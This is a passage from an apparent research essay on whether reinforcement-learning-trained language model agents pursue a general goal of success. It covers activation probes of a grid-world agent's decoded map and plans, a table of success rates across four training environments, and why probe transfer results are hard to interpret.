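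When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the target. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves in those grids were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent associates keys with progress in games. So part of the agent's apparent pursuit of success may be a habit of approaching things that usually accompany success.

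The probes show whether the agent's mistakes make sense given the map of the grid that its activations seem to encode. A small neural network decoded the contents of each square from the activations with up to 75.7% accuracy, and usually placed the agent and the target near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, so the agent may have been taking a sensible route to a target whose position was encoded slightly wrongly.

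The 57.9% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the target, so about half of all moves would look sensible even on a map with the target in a random place. Testing the agent's moves against maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the figure is due to chance. The agent's moves also fit the true grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87%, so the decoded maps are at best a rough guide to its beliefs.

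The activations also contain some information about plans. After the agent had reasoned, another decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it rarely predicted five moves in a row correctly. Copying activations from a different grid changed the agent's choices only when the experimenters copied them at every layer at once, so the experimenters leave open whether the agent uses the information that their probes detect.

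The behaviour and the probes together make it reasonable to say that this agent pursues the target in its prompt. They do not show that it pursues success in general, because every prompt gave it a navigation task. Showing that it does would require the same analysis to work in other environments, and evidence that one shared aim, rather than just a willingness to follow each prompt, explains the agent's choices in all of them.

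### Skills that do not travel

If reinforcement learning gave an agent a general goal of succeeding, one might expect training in one environment to help in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues tested this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) by training Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target), then testing it in all four. The model had already been trained on recorded runs from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates in percent.

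| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in one environment helped a lot there but lowered the success rate in every other environment, even similar ones. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but training in ALFWorld reduced success in ScienceWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on the box puzzle reduced it only to 13.0%.

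These losses are weak evidence about the agent's goals. Adding irrelevant text to what the agent read during WebShop training raised its later success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is higher than before any WebShop training. The tasks and rewards were the same in both versions, so the most likely explanation is that the agent learned to find relevant information in a cluttered description. The earlier practice also reduced losses. Training on Sokoban cut success in WebShop from 38.3% to 34.0% with that practice, and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it.

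Skill can transfer between environments when a success probe does not, because careful reading and step-by-step reasoning can help in many environments without any shared estimate of success. The reverse can also happen, since an agent may accurately represent that it has pushed a box into a corner without knowing how to avoid doing so next time. If the agent solves one puzzle in ten and a probe ranks that run first, the probe's AUROC is 1.0 even though the agent's success rate is 10%. Liu and colleagues did not probe their models, but probing them before and after training would show whether the success signal transfers even where skill declines.

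### When a probe fails to transfer

A failed transfer would not show that an agent's goals are specific to each environment. Signals that work only in the source environment can dominate the probe, as in the simple model of shared and specific directions. The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode. In the grid world, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, while the small neural network identified 75.7%.

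The maze with the wind is an even clearer reason not to infer different goals from poor transfer. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-4B how its score had changed after the wind, whether or not it had received an announcement beforehand. In separate checks, the model could say whether its score had gone up or down. But the AUROC of a probe trained on announced outcomes fell from 0.830 to 0.580 on unannounced ones, although the environment, the reward and the wording of the result were the same. If a different history can cause such a drop, a probe could easily score low when transferred between bug repair and shopping, even if the agent had the same goal in both.
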